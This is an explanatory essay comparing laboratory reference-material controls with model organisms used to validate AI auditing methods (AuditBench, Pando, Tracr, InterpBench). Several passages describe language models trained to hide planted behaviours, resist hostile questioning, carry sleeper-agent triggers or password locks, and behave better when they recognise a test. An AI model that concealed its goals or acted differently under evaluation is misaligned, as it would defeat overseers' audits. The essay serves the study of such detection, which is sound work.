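# Known-answer controls in model auditing: when results on test models carry over to trained networks

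## Known-answer controls in laboratories and in model auditing

A known-answer control is a sample whose correct result the tester knows in advance. Laboratories use these controls to check whether a measuring method works before they trust it on unknown samples. People who audit neural networks similarly plant a behaviour in a language model, check whether their method finds it, and then apply the method to models that companies have trained for use. Both practices assume that a method that works on the control will also work on the unknown samples or trained models, an assumption that failed in a well-documented case in clinical chemistry.

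Ceruloplasmin is a protein that carries copper in the blood. From 1993, manufacturers around the world calibrated their ceruloplasmin tests with the same freeze-dried reference serum, first called BCR-470 and later ERM-DA470. Zegers (2013), of the European Commission's Institute for Reference Materials and Measurements, presented results from two of these tests. Both measured the reference serum without bias, at its certified 205 milligrams per litre, but they gave different results on patients' samples.

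The disagreement can be large. In *Standardization of ceruloplasmin measurements is still an issue* (2010), Infusino, Valente and colleagues ran 30 fresh sera on two manufacturers' instruments while switching from one to the other. The two sets of results correlated well (r = 0.955), but one test read on average 39.1% lower than the other. Six other proteins showed no such discrepancy. Ceruloplasmin has no reference method, so the comparison showed that at least one test was wrong but not which one. Infusino and colleagues did not determine the cause either. The reference serum might behave unlike patients' serum, or a manufacturer might have made an error at some step of its own calibration. A larger comparison, *The importance of commutability of reference materials used as calibrators* (2013), tested 30 sera and three reference materials with six methods. For certain pairs of methods,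 ERM-DA470 did behave unlike the patients' sera, and the British quality-assessment scheme had recorded discrepancies between those same methods.

Model auditing has a similar pair. Researchers have trained "Taboo" models, which give clues to a secret word, and an audit method has recovered the words from the models' internal states. But Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that most test models of this sort learned their behaviour in a short extra round of training on little else, after ordinary training had ended. They built 61 small test models, matched those with the same planted behaviour for how often they showed it, and varied how the behaviour was trained in. When they included the behaviour in a realistic copy of the model's ordinary training, it was often harder to read with their methods. An audit method may therefore find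 a planted behaviour and miss one that arose in ordinary training. This remains uncertain because even the most realistic of the 61 models had its behaviour planted.

### The laboratory's vocabulary

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) publishes the International Vocabulary of Metrology, the standard dictionary of measurement. JCGM's *2.3 measurand* defines the measurand as the quantity that someone intends to measure. An earlier edition defined it as the quantity "subject to measurement", and the new wording allows for an instrument that responds to something other than what its user intended to measure. Auditors run into this too. If someone builds a detector for a model's lies from examples in which most of the lies occur in stories, the detector may well respond to fiction rather than to lying, which is the measurand.

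The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines the matrix as everything in a sample other than the substance of interest (IUPAC Gold Book, *matrix*, 2025). In a ceruloplasmin test, the matrix is the rest of the serum, including water, salts, fats, other proteins and any drug the patient has taken. A matrix effect is the combined effect of these components on the measurement (IUPAC Gold Book, *matrix effect*). If a chemist can attribute the effect to one component, it is called interference.

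JCGM's *5.13 reference material* defines a reference material as one uniform and stable enough in some stated property to be fit for its intended use in measurement. A certified reference material comes with a document that gives the property's value, its uncertainty and the chain of measurements behind it. Making a material uniform and stable can change how it behaves in tests, as Theodorsson (2022) explains for serum in *Reference materials and reference measuring systems*. One donor rarely gives enough serum, so producers pool serum from many. They may add preservatives or more of the substance being measured, then filter the pool and freeze or freeze-dry it. Large proteins owe their shape partly to the water around them, and may not regain it when water is added back after drying. Routine clinical tests work directly on serum, without extracting the protein first, so a change in the protein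 or its surroundings can affect the results of two tests differently. In the 2013 ceruloplasmin comparison, different methods gave essentially the same results on serum stored with the preservative sodium azide, so a comparison using only preserved serum would have found no problem with the methods.

ERM-DA470 lacked commutability. In plain terms, *Understanding and Implementing Commutability* (Miller, 2019) calls a reference material commutable if the same amount of measurand, in the material and in patients' samples, produces the same response in different measuring systems. The formal definition compares how the results of two methods relate on the control with how they relate on real samples, and a laboratory has a set procedure for deciding whether the two relations are close enough. Commutability is therefore a property of a control together with a pair of methods, so the same serum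 may be suitable for one pair of tests and give misleading results with another. *Commutability study on three CRMs evaluating their suitability for calibration* (Linsinger, Auclair and Deprez, 2025) warns against treating the property as universal.

Commutability also does not guarantee a true value. Zegers gives the example of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Freeze-drying reduced the measurable protein by about 20%, but the loss was similar across all antibody-based tests, so the dried material stayed commutable.

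The quality of a control is defined through two methods, even though the user often cares about only one, because real samples come without answers. An auditor with a single method and an ordinary network (one trained for use, with no behaviour planted for testing) has nothing to check the result against. A second method provides at least a comparison. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an auditor runs two methods on ten test models and each finds the planted behaviour in nine. On ten ordinary networks, one method reports the behaviour in six and the other in one. The methods disagree on at least five of those networks, so one of them must be wrong in each case, and nothing in the test-model results indicated this.

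Workers at the New York State Department of Health introduced the term "commutability" in the January 1973 issue of *Clinical Chemistry*, according to the journal's 2020 podcast *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Correction of Bias Caused by Noncommutability*. As Braga and Panteghini (2019) recount in *Commutability of reference and control materials*, Fasce and colleagues applied it only to enzyme preparations, whose measured activity should change from one assay to another as the activity of the same enzyme in human serum does. Later authors extended it to all kinds of reference materials. The idea spread slowly. The standard *Tietz Textbook of Clinical Chemistry* went through three editions without mentioning it and covered it only in 2006. Braga and Panteghini still found colleagues who applied the word to methods or reagents, although it describes a material.

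### How auditors read a network

An audit method is any procedure that measures a property of a network, and it corresponds to a laboratory's measurement procedure. Several of the methods work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer as it processes text.

A linear probe is the simplest tool. The auditor collects activations from texts that have some property and from texts that lack it, then fits a weighted sum of the activation values that separates the two groups. A sparse autoencoder, which needs no labels, is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of "features". The auditor then looks at which texts activate each feature. In one auditing exercise, teams used these features, among other tools, to identify a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model. Szablewski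 and colleagues got little valid signal from sparse autoencoders on their own test models and left them out of their main results.

A language model's final step turns its last activations into a score for every word or word-piece in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies that step to earlier layers to show which words already score highest there. The Jacobian lens refines this method by correcting for the way representations change between layers. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language.

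Activation steering intervenes in the model, while the other methods only read from it. The auditor adds a chosen vector to the activations as the model writes and observes how the text changes. The vector may come from model diffing, in which the auditor runs the same texts through the audited model and the base model it was trained from, then studies the difference. When narrow training has planted a behaviour, amplifying the average difference is often enough to make the behaviour appear even on unrelated prompts. Model diffing requires access to the base model, which an outside auditor may not have.

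An investigator agent is a language model that conducts an audit by choosing among tools, questioning the model under audit, and reporting what seems to be hidden there. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built one to test different sets of tools, and found that the most effective tools used helper models to write varied prompts for the model under audit.

### How a behaviour gets into a test model

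A model organism is a language model trained to have a particular behaviour so that others can test their methods on it. The term comes from biology, where it refers to species such as mice and fruit flies. AuditBench is a collection of 56 such language models. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and does not disclose it when asked.

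Nearly all model organisms begin as a finished model, which the builder then fine-tunes by training it further on a smaller body of data. One behaviour from *The Model Organism Lottery*, a preference for Italian dishes whenever food comes up, illustrates the usual methods. To fine-tune on demonstrations, the builder collects conversations in which a user asks what to cook and the assistant suggests something Italian, then trains the model to produce such replies. To fine-tune on synthetic documents, the builder has another language model write news articles, advertisements or résumés that convey the behaviour indirectly. The model learns the behaviour from training on them, much as it learned facts about the world from its original training text.

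In the common form of preference training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with two answers, one marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, and measures this change against a fixed copy of the starting model to keep the new model from drifting too far from it. Many ordinary models already go through a DPO stage, so Szablewski and colleagues were able to insert a behaviour into a public model's existing preference data and rerun that stage, instead of adding a separate one at the end.

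After training a behaviour into a test model, some builders add a second stage that trains the model to conceal it. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which rebuilt four of the AuditBench behaviours, describes this stage as training on examples in which the model withstood hostile questioning.

The training method used to plant a behaviour can affect how easy the model is to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations, but they did not control for how strongly each model showed its behaviour. When Szablewski and colleagues did, the ranking of training methods varied with the behaviour, the audit method and the base model. Training can also fail to produce the intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13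 AuditBench models against criteria fixed beforehand, and only 7 showed their documented behaviour clearly enough to pass.

### Laboratory terms and their counterparts

With both vocabularies in hand, the terms pair off as follows.

| In the laboratory | In model auditing |
|---|---|
| Measurement procedure | Audit method |
| Measurand, such as the concentration of ceruloplasmin | Audited property, such as how often a model defers to a mistaken user |
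| Patient's sample | Ordinary network |
| Matrix | Host network: everything in the network other than the audited property |
| Matrix effect | Change in the result that comes from the host network |
| Reference material | Model organism, or another network whose content someone built in |
| Spike: a known amount added to a real sample | Known behaviour planted in a copy of the network under audit |
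| Blank: a sample known to lack the substance | Network known to lack the property |
| Commutable control | Test network on which two audit methods relate as they do on ordinary networks |

The analogy with laboratory controls is imperfect in places. Every instrument reports ceruloplasmin in milligrams per litre, so Infusino and colleagues could express the disagreement as a percentage. Audit methods have no common scale. Szablewski and colleagues scored activation oracles by how often an investigator model recovered the behaviour, steering by a relevance grade from 1 to 5, and the two lenses by the probability assigned to relevant words, so the differences between these scores are not meaningful. The closest equivalent to a concentration is the expression rate, the share of relevant prompts on which a model shows its planted behaviour, but it depends on which prompts the auditor picks and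 who judges the replies.

Laboratories have faced a similar difficulty. Thyroid-stimulating hormone circulates as a mixture of molecular variants, so no pure substance can define its amount. The World Health Organization issues a standard made from pooled human pituitary glands and assigns it a value by convention, as Theodorsson explains. Auditors have no such agreed standard for deference or secret loyalty. They can sometimes do without one, because JCGM's definition also covers properties that have no magnitude, such as the sequence of a piece of DNA, and whether a model has a hidden loyalty is a property of this kind. But a yes-or-no answer leaves out the size of any disagreement, and so much of the information a laboratory would use in a comparison.

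Ordinary networks are also scarce, and many are related by descent. A laboratory that needs 30 patients' samples can collect them from 30 people. For substances that occur as complex mixtures, Theodorsson puts the number needed nearer 80, so that the peculiarities of individual samples average out. Few organisations, however, train large models from scratch, successive models from one company share data and methods, and many models in circulation are further-trained copies of a common ancestor. Test models have the same weakness. All 61 in *The Model Organism Lottery* descend from two base models. An auditor who examines 30 descendants of one network has a sample closer to one network than to 30, because a quirk of the ancestor can push all the results the same way.

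Finally, a network may respond to being tested. JCGM describes a milder form of this problem, in which a voltmeter draws some current from a battery and so lowers the voltage it measures, and notes that one can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter. Copying out a network's activations does not disturb them, but a prompt can look like a test, and a model that recognises one may behave better than it does in use. The model may do so without mentioning the test in anything it writes, a problem that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) examines. An auditor who suspects that a model has recognised a test cannot make a similar correction, because nobody knows what to measure in place of the internal resistances.

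## Decide what the control has to show

An auditor who finds a planted behaviour in a test model has learned something about the audit method. How much depends on what the auditor then wants to claim about ordinary networks. Four claims are common:

1. The method can detect the property at all.
2. Method A detects it better than method B.
3. The method misses a stated share of cases.
4. A clean result means that the property is absent.

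Claims further down the list require more of the control results to recur on ordinary networks. Suppose method A finds a planted behaviour in 90% of test models and method B finds it in 80%, and each raises a false alarm on 5% of blanks, the networks that lack the behaviour. On ordinary networks A's rate could fall to 30%, and the claim that A detects the behaviour would still hold, because A would report it far more often where it is present than where it is absent. But if B's rate fell only to 60%, the claim that A beats B would be false, and an auditor who chose A because of the controls would have chosen the worse method. The claim that A misses one case in ten requires the 90% itself to carry over. A fall to 70% would triple the misses, even if B fell further and A remained the better method.

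A clean result is harder still to interpret, because its meaning also depends on how common the property is. Let p be the share of audited networks that have the property, m the share of those that the method misses, and f the rate of false alarms on the rest. The chance that a network with a clean result has the property after all is then

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

With p at 10%, m at 10% and f at 5%, this chance is 1.2%. If the method misses 60% of cases on ordinary networks, the chance rises to 6.6%, not far below the 10% the auditor started with. The value of m also has to hold for every form the property might take in a real network, including forms that nobody has thought to plant.

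### Setting a tolerance from the decision

The tolerance, written C, is the largest difference between controls and real samples that would leave the decision unchanged. The auditor has to set it before the study, since anyone who sets it after seeing the results can choose a value that suits them. *Recommendations for assessing commutability of a replacement batch* also asks laboratories to set it before designing the study, because it affects how many repeat measurements they need.

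Older laboratory procedures take the limit for accepting a reference material from the data. The laboratory measures patients' samples with two methods and accepts the material if its difference between the methods falls within the scatter of the patients' differences. Imprecise methods produce more scatter, which makes it easier for a poor material to pass. *IFCC Working Group Recommendations for Assessing Commutability Part 1* (Miller, Schimmel and colleagues, 2018) instead recommends one limit for all methods in a study, based on how large a difference would affect medical decisions. An imprecise method then makes the result inconclusive instead of helping the material pass.

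Miller, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Recommendations for Setting a Criterion for Assessing Commutability*, derive the limit from the largest uncertainty a patient's result may have. They allot a fraction of that uncertainty to the reference material, then estimate how many measurements the study would need, to see whether the limit is practical. *Strengthening the interpretation of longitudinal EQA data*, a study of samples that quality-assessment schemes send to many laboratories, similarly allots 40–50% of the scheme's permitted deviation to the control material and the rest to the measuring methods. For sodium, the material's share was ±1.5%.

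*Commutability assessment of new standard reference materials*, a paper on vitamin D, reports that tolerances in recent studies of various substances ranged from 4% to 23.7%. Some investigators based theirs on how much the substance varies naturally in people, others on official guidelines or on what routine methods achieve. *Using native human sera to assess the suitability of external quality assessment* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus, and that the strict derivation may require studies too large to carry out.

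An auditor can work backwards from the decision in the same way. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a company will release a model after a clean audit only if the chance that it has the behaviour is at most 3%. Solving the formula for m then gives a maximum acceptable miss rate of about 26%. Method A missed 10% of the controls, which leaves a margin of 16 percentage points. If the auditor reserves half of that margin for chance error in the 10% estimate, C is the remaining 8 points. Estimating the miss rate on controls to within 8 points (with 95% confidence) takes about 54 independent test models, and estimating it to within 4 points takes about 216. AuditBench's 56 models would be just enough for the 8-point estimate if they were independent, but they are not, because they share 14 behaviours.

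With the same results, the weaker claims can hold despite larger changes. A stays ahead of B as long as the gap between them shrinks by less than 10 points. To show that A detects the behaviour at all, its detection rate only has to exceed the false-alarm rate, so it can fall by almost 85 points.

### Stating the measurand: the example of Pando

A tolerance limits a difference in some quantity, and the auditor has to specify that quantity. The choice is not obvious, because many test models reveal their planted behaviour when asked about it. An auditor who uses a tool to read such a model's activations may credit the tool with information that a direct question would have revealed. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder, and they built 720 test models to remove it.

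Each model answers a yes-or-no question in one of three scenarios: buying a car, choosing a film, or judging whether a request violates a policy. Each case has ten named fields, such as a car's brand, price and mileage, and the correct answer follows a randomly drawn decision tree that uses one to four of them. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, on 100,000 examples per tree, and kept only models that followed their tree on more than 95% of new cases. There are 20 models for every combination of scenario, tree depth and explanation condition.

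The three explanation conditions determine what a model writes about its own decisions. In the faithful condition, the training answers include a short reason that names the fields the tree used. In the no-explanation condition, the answers are only yes or no. In the unfaithful condition, they include a confident reason from a different tree that shares no fields with the true one.

Zhong and colleagues test a tool by showing a language model, the investigator, ten cases with the test model's answers and the tool's output on those cases. The investigator writes a rule, and a second language model applies it to 90 further cases. The score is the share of the test model's answers that the rule predicts. In one baseline, the investigator gets only the ten answers. In another, it also gets the test model's own explanation, which they obtain by adding "because" after the test model's yes or no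 and letting it continue. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with 90% confidence intervals of about two points either way.

| Given to the investigator besides ten answers | No explanation | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
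| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Gradients measure how strongly a small change in each field would alter the model's preference for yes over no, and RelP is a refinement of this method. Circuit tracing maps which internal features contributed to an answer. When the model explains itself faithfully, asking the model works better than any tool. When it gives no explanation or a false one, only the two gradient-based tools are clearly better than having the model's answers alone. RelP improves on the answers by 4.7 points when there is no explanation and by 3.7 points when the explanation is false.

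Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a tool can improve predictions. Let I be the information that the tool's output adds about the model's next answer for someone who already has the ten examples, the explanation and the new case. The tool can raise the best possible predictor's accuracy by at most √(I/2), which is zero when I is zero. Real investigators are not the best possible predictors, so a tool could still help them by restating what the examples already contain in a form that is easier to use. A gain in the table therefore need not come from new information.

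The size of RelP's advantage depends on what is measured. Zhong and colleagues also scored whether the investigator named the right fields, penalising both missing and wrong ones. In the no-explanation condition, RelP led the bare answers by 16.8 points on this score and by 4.7 points on predicting decisions. On the deepest trees, the leads were 22.7 and 3.6 points, because the investigator often identified the fields that mattered but not the thresholds. RelP would therefore be far more useful to an auditor checking whether a lending model uses an applicant's age than to one trying to predict the model's decisions.

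Some tools measured something else. The logit lens mostly detected that the text was about a car's brand or colour, whether or not the model used them to decide. Which field a score belonged to explained 47% of the variation in logit lens scores, and whether the field was in the tree explained about 2%. For RelP, the field explained 3% and whether it was in the tree explained 56%.

### Whether failure on an easy control carries over

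Pando's decision trees over ten labelled fields are much simpler than a hidden loyalty. Zhong and colleagues accept that success on Pando does not guarantee success elsewhere, but they argue that methods that struggle in such a favourable setting are unlikely to cope with real audits. In a personal recap of *Pando*, one of them trusts the negative results more than the positive ones for this reason and recommends the benchmark as a sanity check. The gradient tools' gains may shrink in real audits, where the properties may not correspond to words in the prompt as closely as Pando's fields do.

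This argument assumes that the control is easier than an ordinary network in every respect that matters to the method. A simple rule is easier to find, but the training that planted it may have damaged the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 of the Pando models on the same rules with less damage to their general abilities. In one of them, the decision to buy a car depended mostly on its brand. Using the logit lens on the original model, the investigator usually found a rule about price alone, and its accuracy was 56%. On the retrained version it usually found both brand and price, and accuracy rose to 76%. In cases where the model said no because the car was a BMW, the word "BMW" rose from an average rank of about 23 to about 8 in the lens's output. Anyone who dismissed the logit lens because it failed on the original model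 would have been judging it partly on the damage done by training.

Across the 80 pairs, the logit lens improved most where general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Changes in four measures of the models' health accounted for a quarter of the variation in its improvement, beyond what tree depth explained. Most of the other tools showed no such link. The evidence is correlational, but the paired design avoids a confound that Wang and colleagues found in the original models taken alone. Among those models, healthier ones were easier for every investigator, even the one that saw only ten answers and no internal readings, because easier rules were both quicker to guess and less damaging to train in. The correlation disappeared once Wang and colleagues allowed for the difficulty of the rules.

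A healthier model is not always easier to read. Wang and colleagues also trained models with biases in medical reasoning. Among the models biased by patients' race, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with better medical knowledge, but among the models biased by gender, it revealed less in those with better chat quality.

So Pando's argument holds only for methods that the control does not handicap. If a method fails on that control, there is good reason to try it on one without the handicap before giving up on it. Success on the control is no more reliable a guide, since Szablewski and colleagues found that more realistic training often made behaviours harder to read.

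### Three types of model organism

Builders can also try to make a control harder than the real case. Francis Rhys Ward divides model organisms by purpose into worst-case, natural and constructed ones.

Worst-case organisms make the problem as hard as possible. Examples are password-locked models, which hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and sleeper agents, whose harmful behaviour waits for a trigger. The reasoning is the opposite of Pando's. A method that succeeds on the harder case should also succeed on the real one. If so, success is evidence that the method can detect the property, and the miss rate on the organisms is an upper limit on the real miss rate. Failure is only weak evidence that the method would fail on the real case, which may be easier.

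Ward wants builders to have good reason to believe that their organism is harder, and AuditBench, which Ward counts as worst-case, shows why this is difficult. Sheshadri and colleagues trained its models not to confess. But Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) reports that, of 18,584 pieces of text from AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents, 15.2% mentioned a fictional AI system or laboratory from those documents. In a sample of 300 such leaks, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of these also described the hidden behaviour as fact. A model that acquired the same behaviour in ordinary training would have no such documents to repeat. One commenter thought the paper's evidence of general damage was weak, but agreed that the planted behaviours were too conspicuous for a good stress test of auditing.

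Natural organisms come from a plausible change to a realistic training process. Ward's example is emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning leads to misbehaviour well outside the subject of the training data. Because the behaviour arises much as it might in a company's own training, these organisms are the best basis for comparing methods or estimating a miss rate, provided there are enough of them from different training processes. But the builder has less control over what the model learns, and so knows the right answer less exactly.

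Constructed organisms have the property because someone trained it in directly, in ways no company would use on a product. Models trained to scheme are constructed organisms, and by this definition so are Pando's. They can show that a method can detect a property. They support a comparison between methods only if the ranking holds across several sets built in different ways. Ward similarly puts more trust in behaviour that recurs across independent training methods. *On Model Organisms* (2026) compares these models to mice bred to develop cancer. The mice typically fall ill young and otherwise healthy, while human patients are often old, with weak immune systems, so a treatment that works in the mice may fail in people. The same essay distinguishes "knockouts", which are models that skip a stage of training. Knockouts show what that stage does, but they support none of the four claims unless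 the missing stage happens to produce the property under audit.

Worst-case organisms are the most useful for supporting the claim that a clean result means the property is absent, because an upper limit on m also limits the chance that a network with a clean result has the property. But the limit covers only the forms of the property that someone has built, and no control can provide p, the share of ordinary networks that have the property.

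## Choose a control and check its answer

Builders of controls have to trade certainty against realism. If they set every weight of a small network by hand, they know exactly what it computes, but nobody would deploy such a network. A language model trained to flatter its users is much closer to a real product, but its builders know only how it behaves, not which of its weights are responsible. Networks trained to follow a specified program, and artificial activations with no network behind them, fall between these extremes. Whichever control the auditor chooses, the auditor needs to check its stated answer, because a wrong answer can make a good audit method look bad or a bad one look good.

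### Networks built by hand

Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of four small networks by hand. An LSTM is an older type of network that processes text one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each symbol to the next. Hao's simplest network checks whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory is a single number that goes up by 0.46 for each a and down by the same amount for each b. After the last symbol, the network converts this total into a score and outputs yes if the score is above 0.22. The string "aab" leaves a total of 0.46 and a score of 0.43, so the output is yes. The string "ab" leaves zero, so the output is no.

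Two of the other networks check whether a string contains one of four pairs of letters in order, such as an a with a b somewhere after it. One keeps counters, and the other imitates a finite-state machine, which moves between a fixed list of states as it reads. The remaining network predicts the next closing bracket in a string of nested brackets. All four solve their tasks perfectly.

Hao used these networks to test five attribution methods, which score how much each input symbol contributed to a network's output. The tasks are simple enough for anyone to work out which symbols should score highly, but every method got some of them wrong.

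| Method | How it scores a symbol | One of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Blanks out the symbol and records the change in output | Gave both a's in "aacb" zero, because deleting either one leaves a pair intact |
| Saliency | Takes the derivative of the output with respect to the input | Gave every symbol zero in the counting task |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies that derivative by the input | Scored only the last symbol in the finite-state network |
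| Integrated gradients | Averages gradient × input along a path from a blank input to the real one | Gave erratic scores in the finite-state network |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Divides the output score among the inputs, layer by layer | Missed the first letter of each pair in the counter network |

Only gradient × input and integrated gradients fully matched Hao's expectations, and only on the counting task.

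The two letter-pair networks agree on every string, but the methods did much better on the one with counters. In one test, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol until no pair remained. On the counter network, integrated gradients deleted 47.5% of the string on average, close to the minimum possible of 42.7%. On the finite-state network it deleted 94.9%, hardly better than deleting at random (96.1%). An auditor does not know which kind of computation a trained network uses, so they cannot tell which result to expect.

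Some of the errors also depend on the extreme weights that Hao chose. On the counting network, LRP gave zero to any opening part of a string that had equal numbers of a's and b's, apparently because the counter returns to exactly zero there. Hao then rebuilt the network with gates (the parts that control what the memory keeps) slightly less than fully open, so that the counter no longer returned to exactly zero. Two rebuilt versions both classified every test string correctly, but LRP produced these zero scores for 22% of strings on one and 99.8% on the other, which had more extreme gates. Laboratories would call this a matrix effect, because the behaviour is the same and only the host network differs.

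### Programs compiled into transformers

Today's language models are transformers, not LSTMs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in a text. Attention layers move information between positions, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers process each position separately. Every layer reads from these lists and adds its results to them. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of layer.

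One of the programs, `frac_prevs`, calculates at each position what fraction of the symbols so far are x's. It has three lines:

1. Set `is_x` to 1 where the symbol is x and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average `is_x` over the selected positions and store the result as `frac_prevs`.

Tracr gives every variable its own place in the list. For this program the list has 14 entries. Twelve hold the symbol, its position and a constant, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. Tracr turns the first line of the program into an MLP that works as a lookup table. Wherever the entry for "the symbol is x" equals 1, the MLP writes a 1 into the `is_x` entry.

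The other two lines become a single attention head with two weight matrices. One matrix scores every pair of positions, 1 if the program selects the pair and 0 if it does not, and Tracr multiplies these scores by 100. The head then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Since e^100 is vastly larger than e^0, the selected positions share the attention equally and the others get practically none. The other matrix copies the resulting average of `is_x` into the `frac_prevs` entry. For the input "xacx", the network computes the following:

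| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x`, after the MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention to each position so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the attention head | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The builder knows what every entry means and which layer fills it, so they can check what a method's result implies. A linear probe trained to detect x's would succeed at every layer of this network, including those before the MLP, because the input already records which symbol is which. It would be wrong to conclude from the probe's success before the MLP that the network had already computed `is_x`.

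Compiled networks need checking too. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) collects 121 programs with their compiled weights. A language model drafted the programs, but only 49 drafts were correct, so Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the rest. Each program had to run without errors and agree with an ordinary Python function on 1,000 test inputs. It then had to pass Tracr's validator, which catches some programs that do not convert into equivalent weights, and compile without errors. Finally, the compiled transformer had to give the right outputs on the same 1,000 inputs. These checks cover only the network's outputs, so the auditor still relies on the compiler for how the network computes them.

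Compiled networks are unusually easy to read, because each variable has its own entry and most of the weights are zero. Lindner and colleagues therefore treat success on them as a minimum requirement for a method. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method that can interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret compiled ones, which would make failure informative. But Lindner and colleagues allow for exceptions, because a method might rely on something that trained networks have and compiled ones lack. Thurnherr and Scheurer recommend using their collection to test methods but not to develop them, because it is small and its weights are so unlike trained ones.

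### Networks trained to contain a circuit

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their compiled networks more realistic by training them to use shorter lists of numbers internally. `frac_prevs` worked about as well with 6 entries as with 14. A program that sorts numbers also kept almost perfect accuracy, but its layers produced different outputs than before (the average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means an identical direction). The compiled version recorded where each number should go by setting one of several entries to 1. The compressed version seems to have stored the destination as a single quantity, so the compiler's labels no longer described it exactly. Even limited training can therefore change a network's mechanism while barely affecting its accuracy. To train a network and still know its mechanism, a builder has to constrain the mechanism during training.

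One way to do this is with interchange interventions, which test whether a component does a particular job. *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (Evan Anders, 2024) explains them with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose one component is meant to add the first two. The tester runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves that component's activations, which should represent 9. The tester then runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the component's activations with the saved ones. If the component adds the first two numbers as intended, the network will output 12 (9 + 3) instead of 6.

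Interchange intervention training turns this test into a training objective. The builder assigns each step of a program to a component of the network. During training, the builder makes the same swaps in the program and in the network, and penalises the network whenever the two outputs differ.

This leaves a gap, because the training never intervenes on components without an assigned step. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the problem in *INTERPBENCH* with a network of three components, one of which should compute 3x + 2. Suppose it does, but another component adds x and the third subtracts it. The network always gives the right answer, and every swap in the assigned component has the right effect. But the other two components also affect the output. For an input of 1 the network outputs 5, and if the tester replaces the adding component's activations with those from an input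 of 4, it outputs 8. An audit method that reported all three components would be correct but would be scored as wrong against the builder's answer.

Gupta and colleagues therefore added a stricter penalty, which applies whenever a swap in an unassigned component changes the output. They used this method to build the 86 transformers of InterpBench. Of these, 85 implement Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench. The other implements a simplified version of a circuit proposed to explain how GPT-2, an early language model, identifies which of two people in a sentence is receiving something. For the 16 models in their main evaluation, training continued until every swap on the validation data had the intended effect. Some unassigned components often changed the output when the stricter penalty was absent, but they had little effect once it was added.

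Gupta and colleagues also tried interventions that the training had not used. When they replaced a component's activations with their average, only components in the intended circuit mattered, but when they used zeros instead, some others did too. This can happen because the strict penalty allows an unassigned component to contribute a constant amount, which swapping leaves in place and zeroing removes. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. The control's answer is therefore best established for the inputs and the kind of intervention used in training.

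Anders points out that if training intervenes on only one unassigned component at a time, two of them could learn to do the same job and compensate for each other. To prevent this, Anders intervened on random subsets, with a 50% chance of including each unassigned component. Anders also trained models in which several circuits share an MLP, hoping to produce neurons that respond to unrelated things, as neurons in ordinary networks often do. Anders did not have time to check whether this had happened, so these models are not yet known-answer controls for that property.

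Training a circuit into a model this precisely can also handicap some methods. On InterpBench, a method that finds circuits by intervening on the network clearly beat one that learns which components to keep by gradient descent (p ≈ 0.0004), although earlier comparisons on a few tasks had found little difference. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, possibly because the models had been trained to 100% accuracy on every swap. If so, the result partly reflects how the controls were made. InterpBench models resemble ordinarily trained transformers more than compiled models do, but each is small and performs a single task.

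### Synthetic activations with known features

Some audit methods need only activations, which a tester can generate without a network. Researchers often test sparse autoencoders this way. These are meant to break activations down into a dictionary of features. The tester chooses a set of directions to serve as the true features, makes each artificial activation by adding together a few of them at random strengths, and then checks whether the autoencoder recovers the directions.

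*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a small recipe of this kind. Each sample combines exactly 5 of 100 random directions in a 50-dimensional space. Because there are more directions than dimensions, the directions overlap, as many researchers believe features do in language models. A constant offset in one dimension imitates the unusually large values found in real activations.

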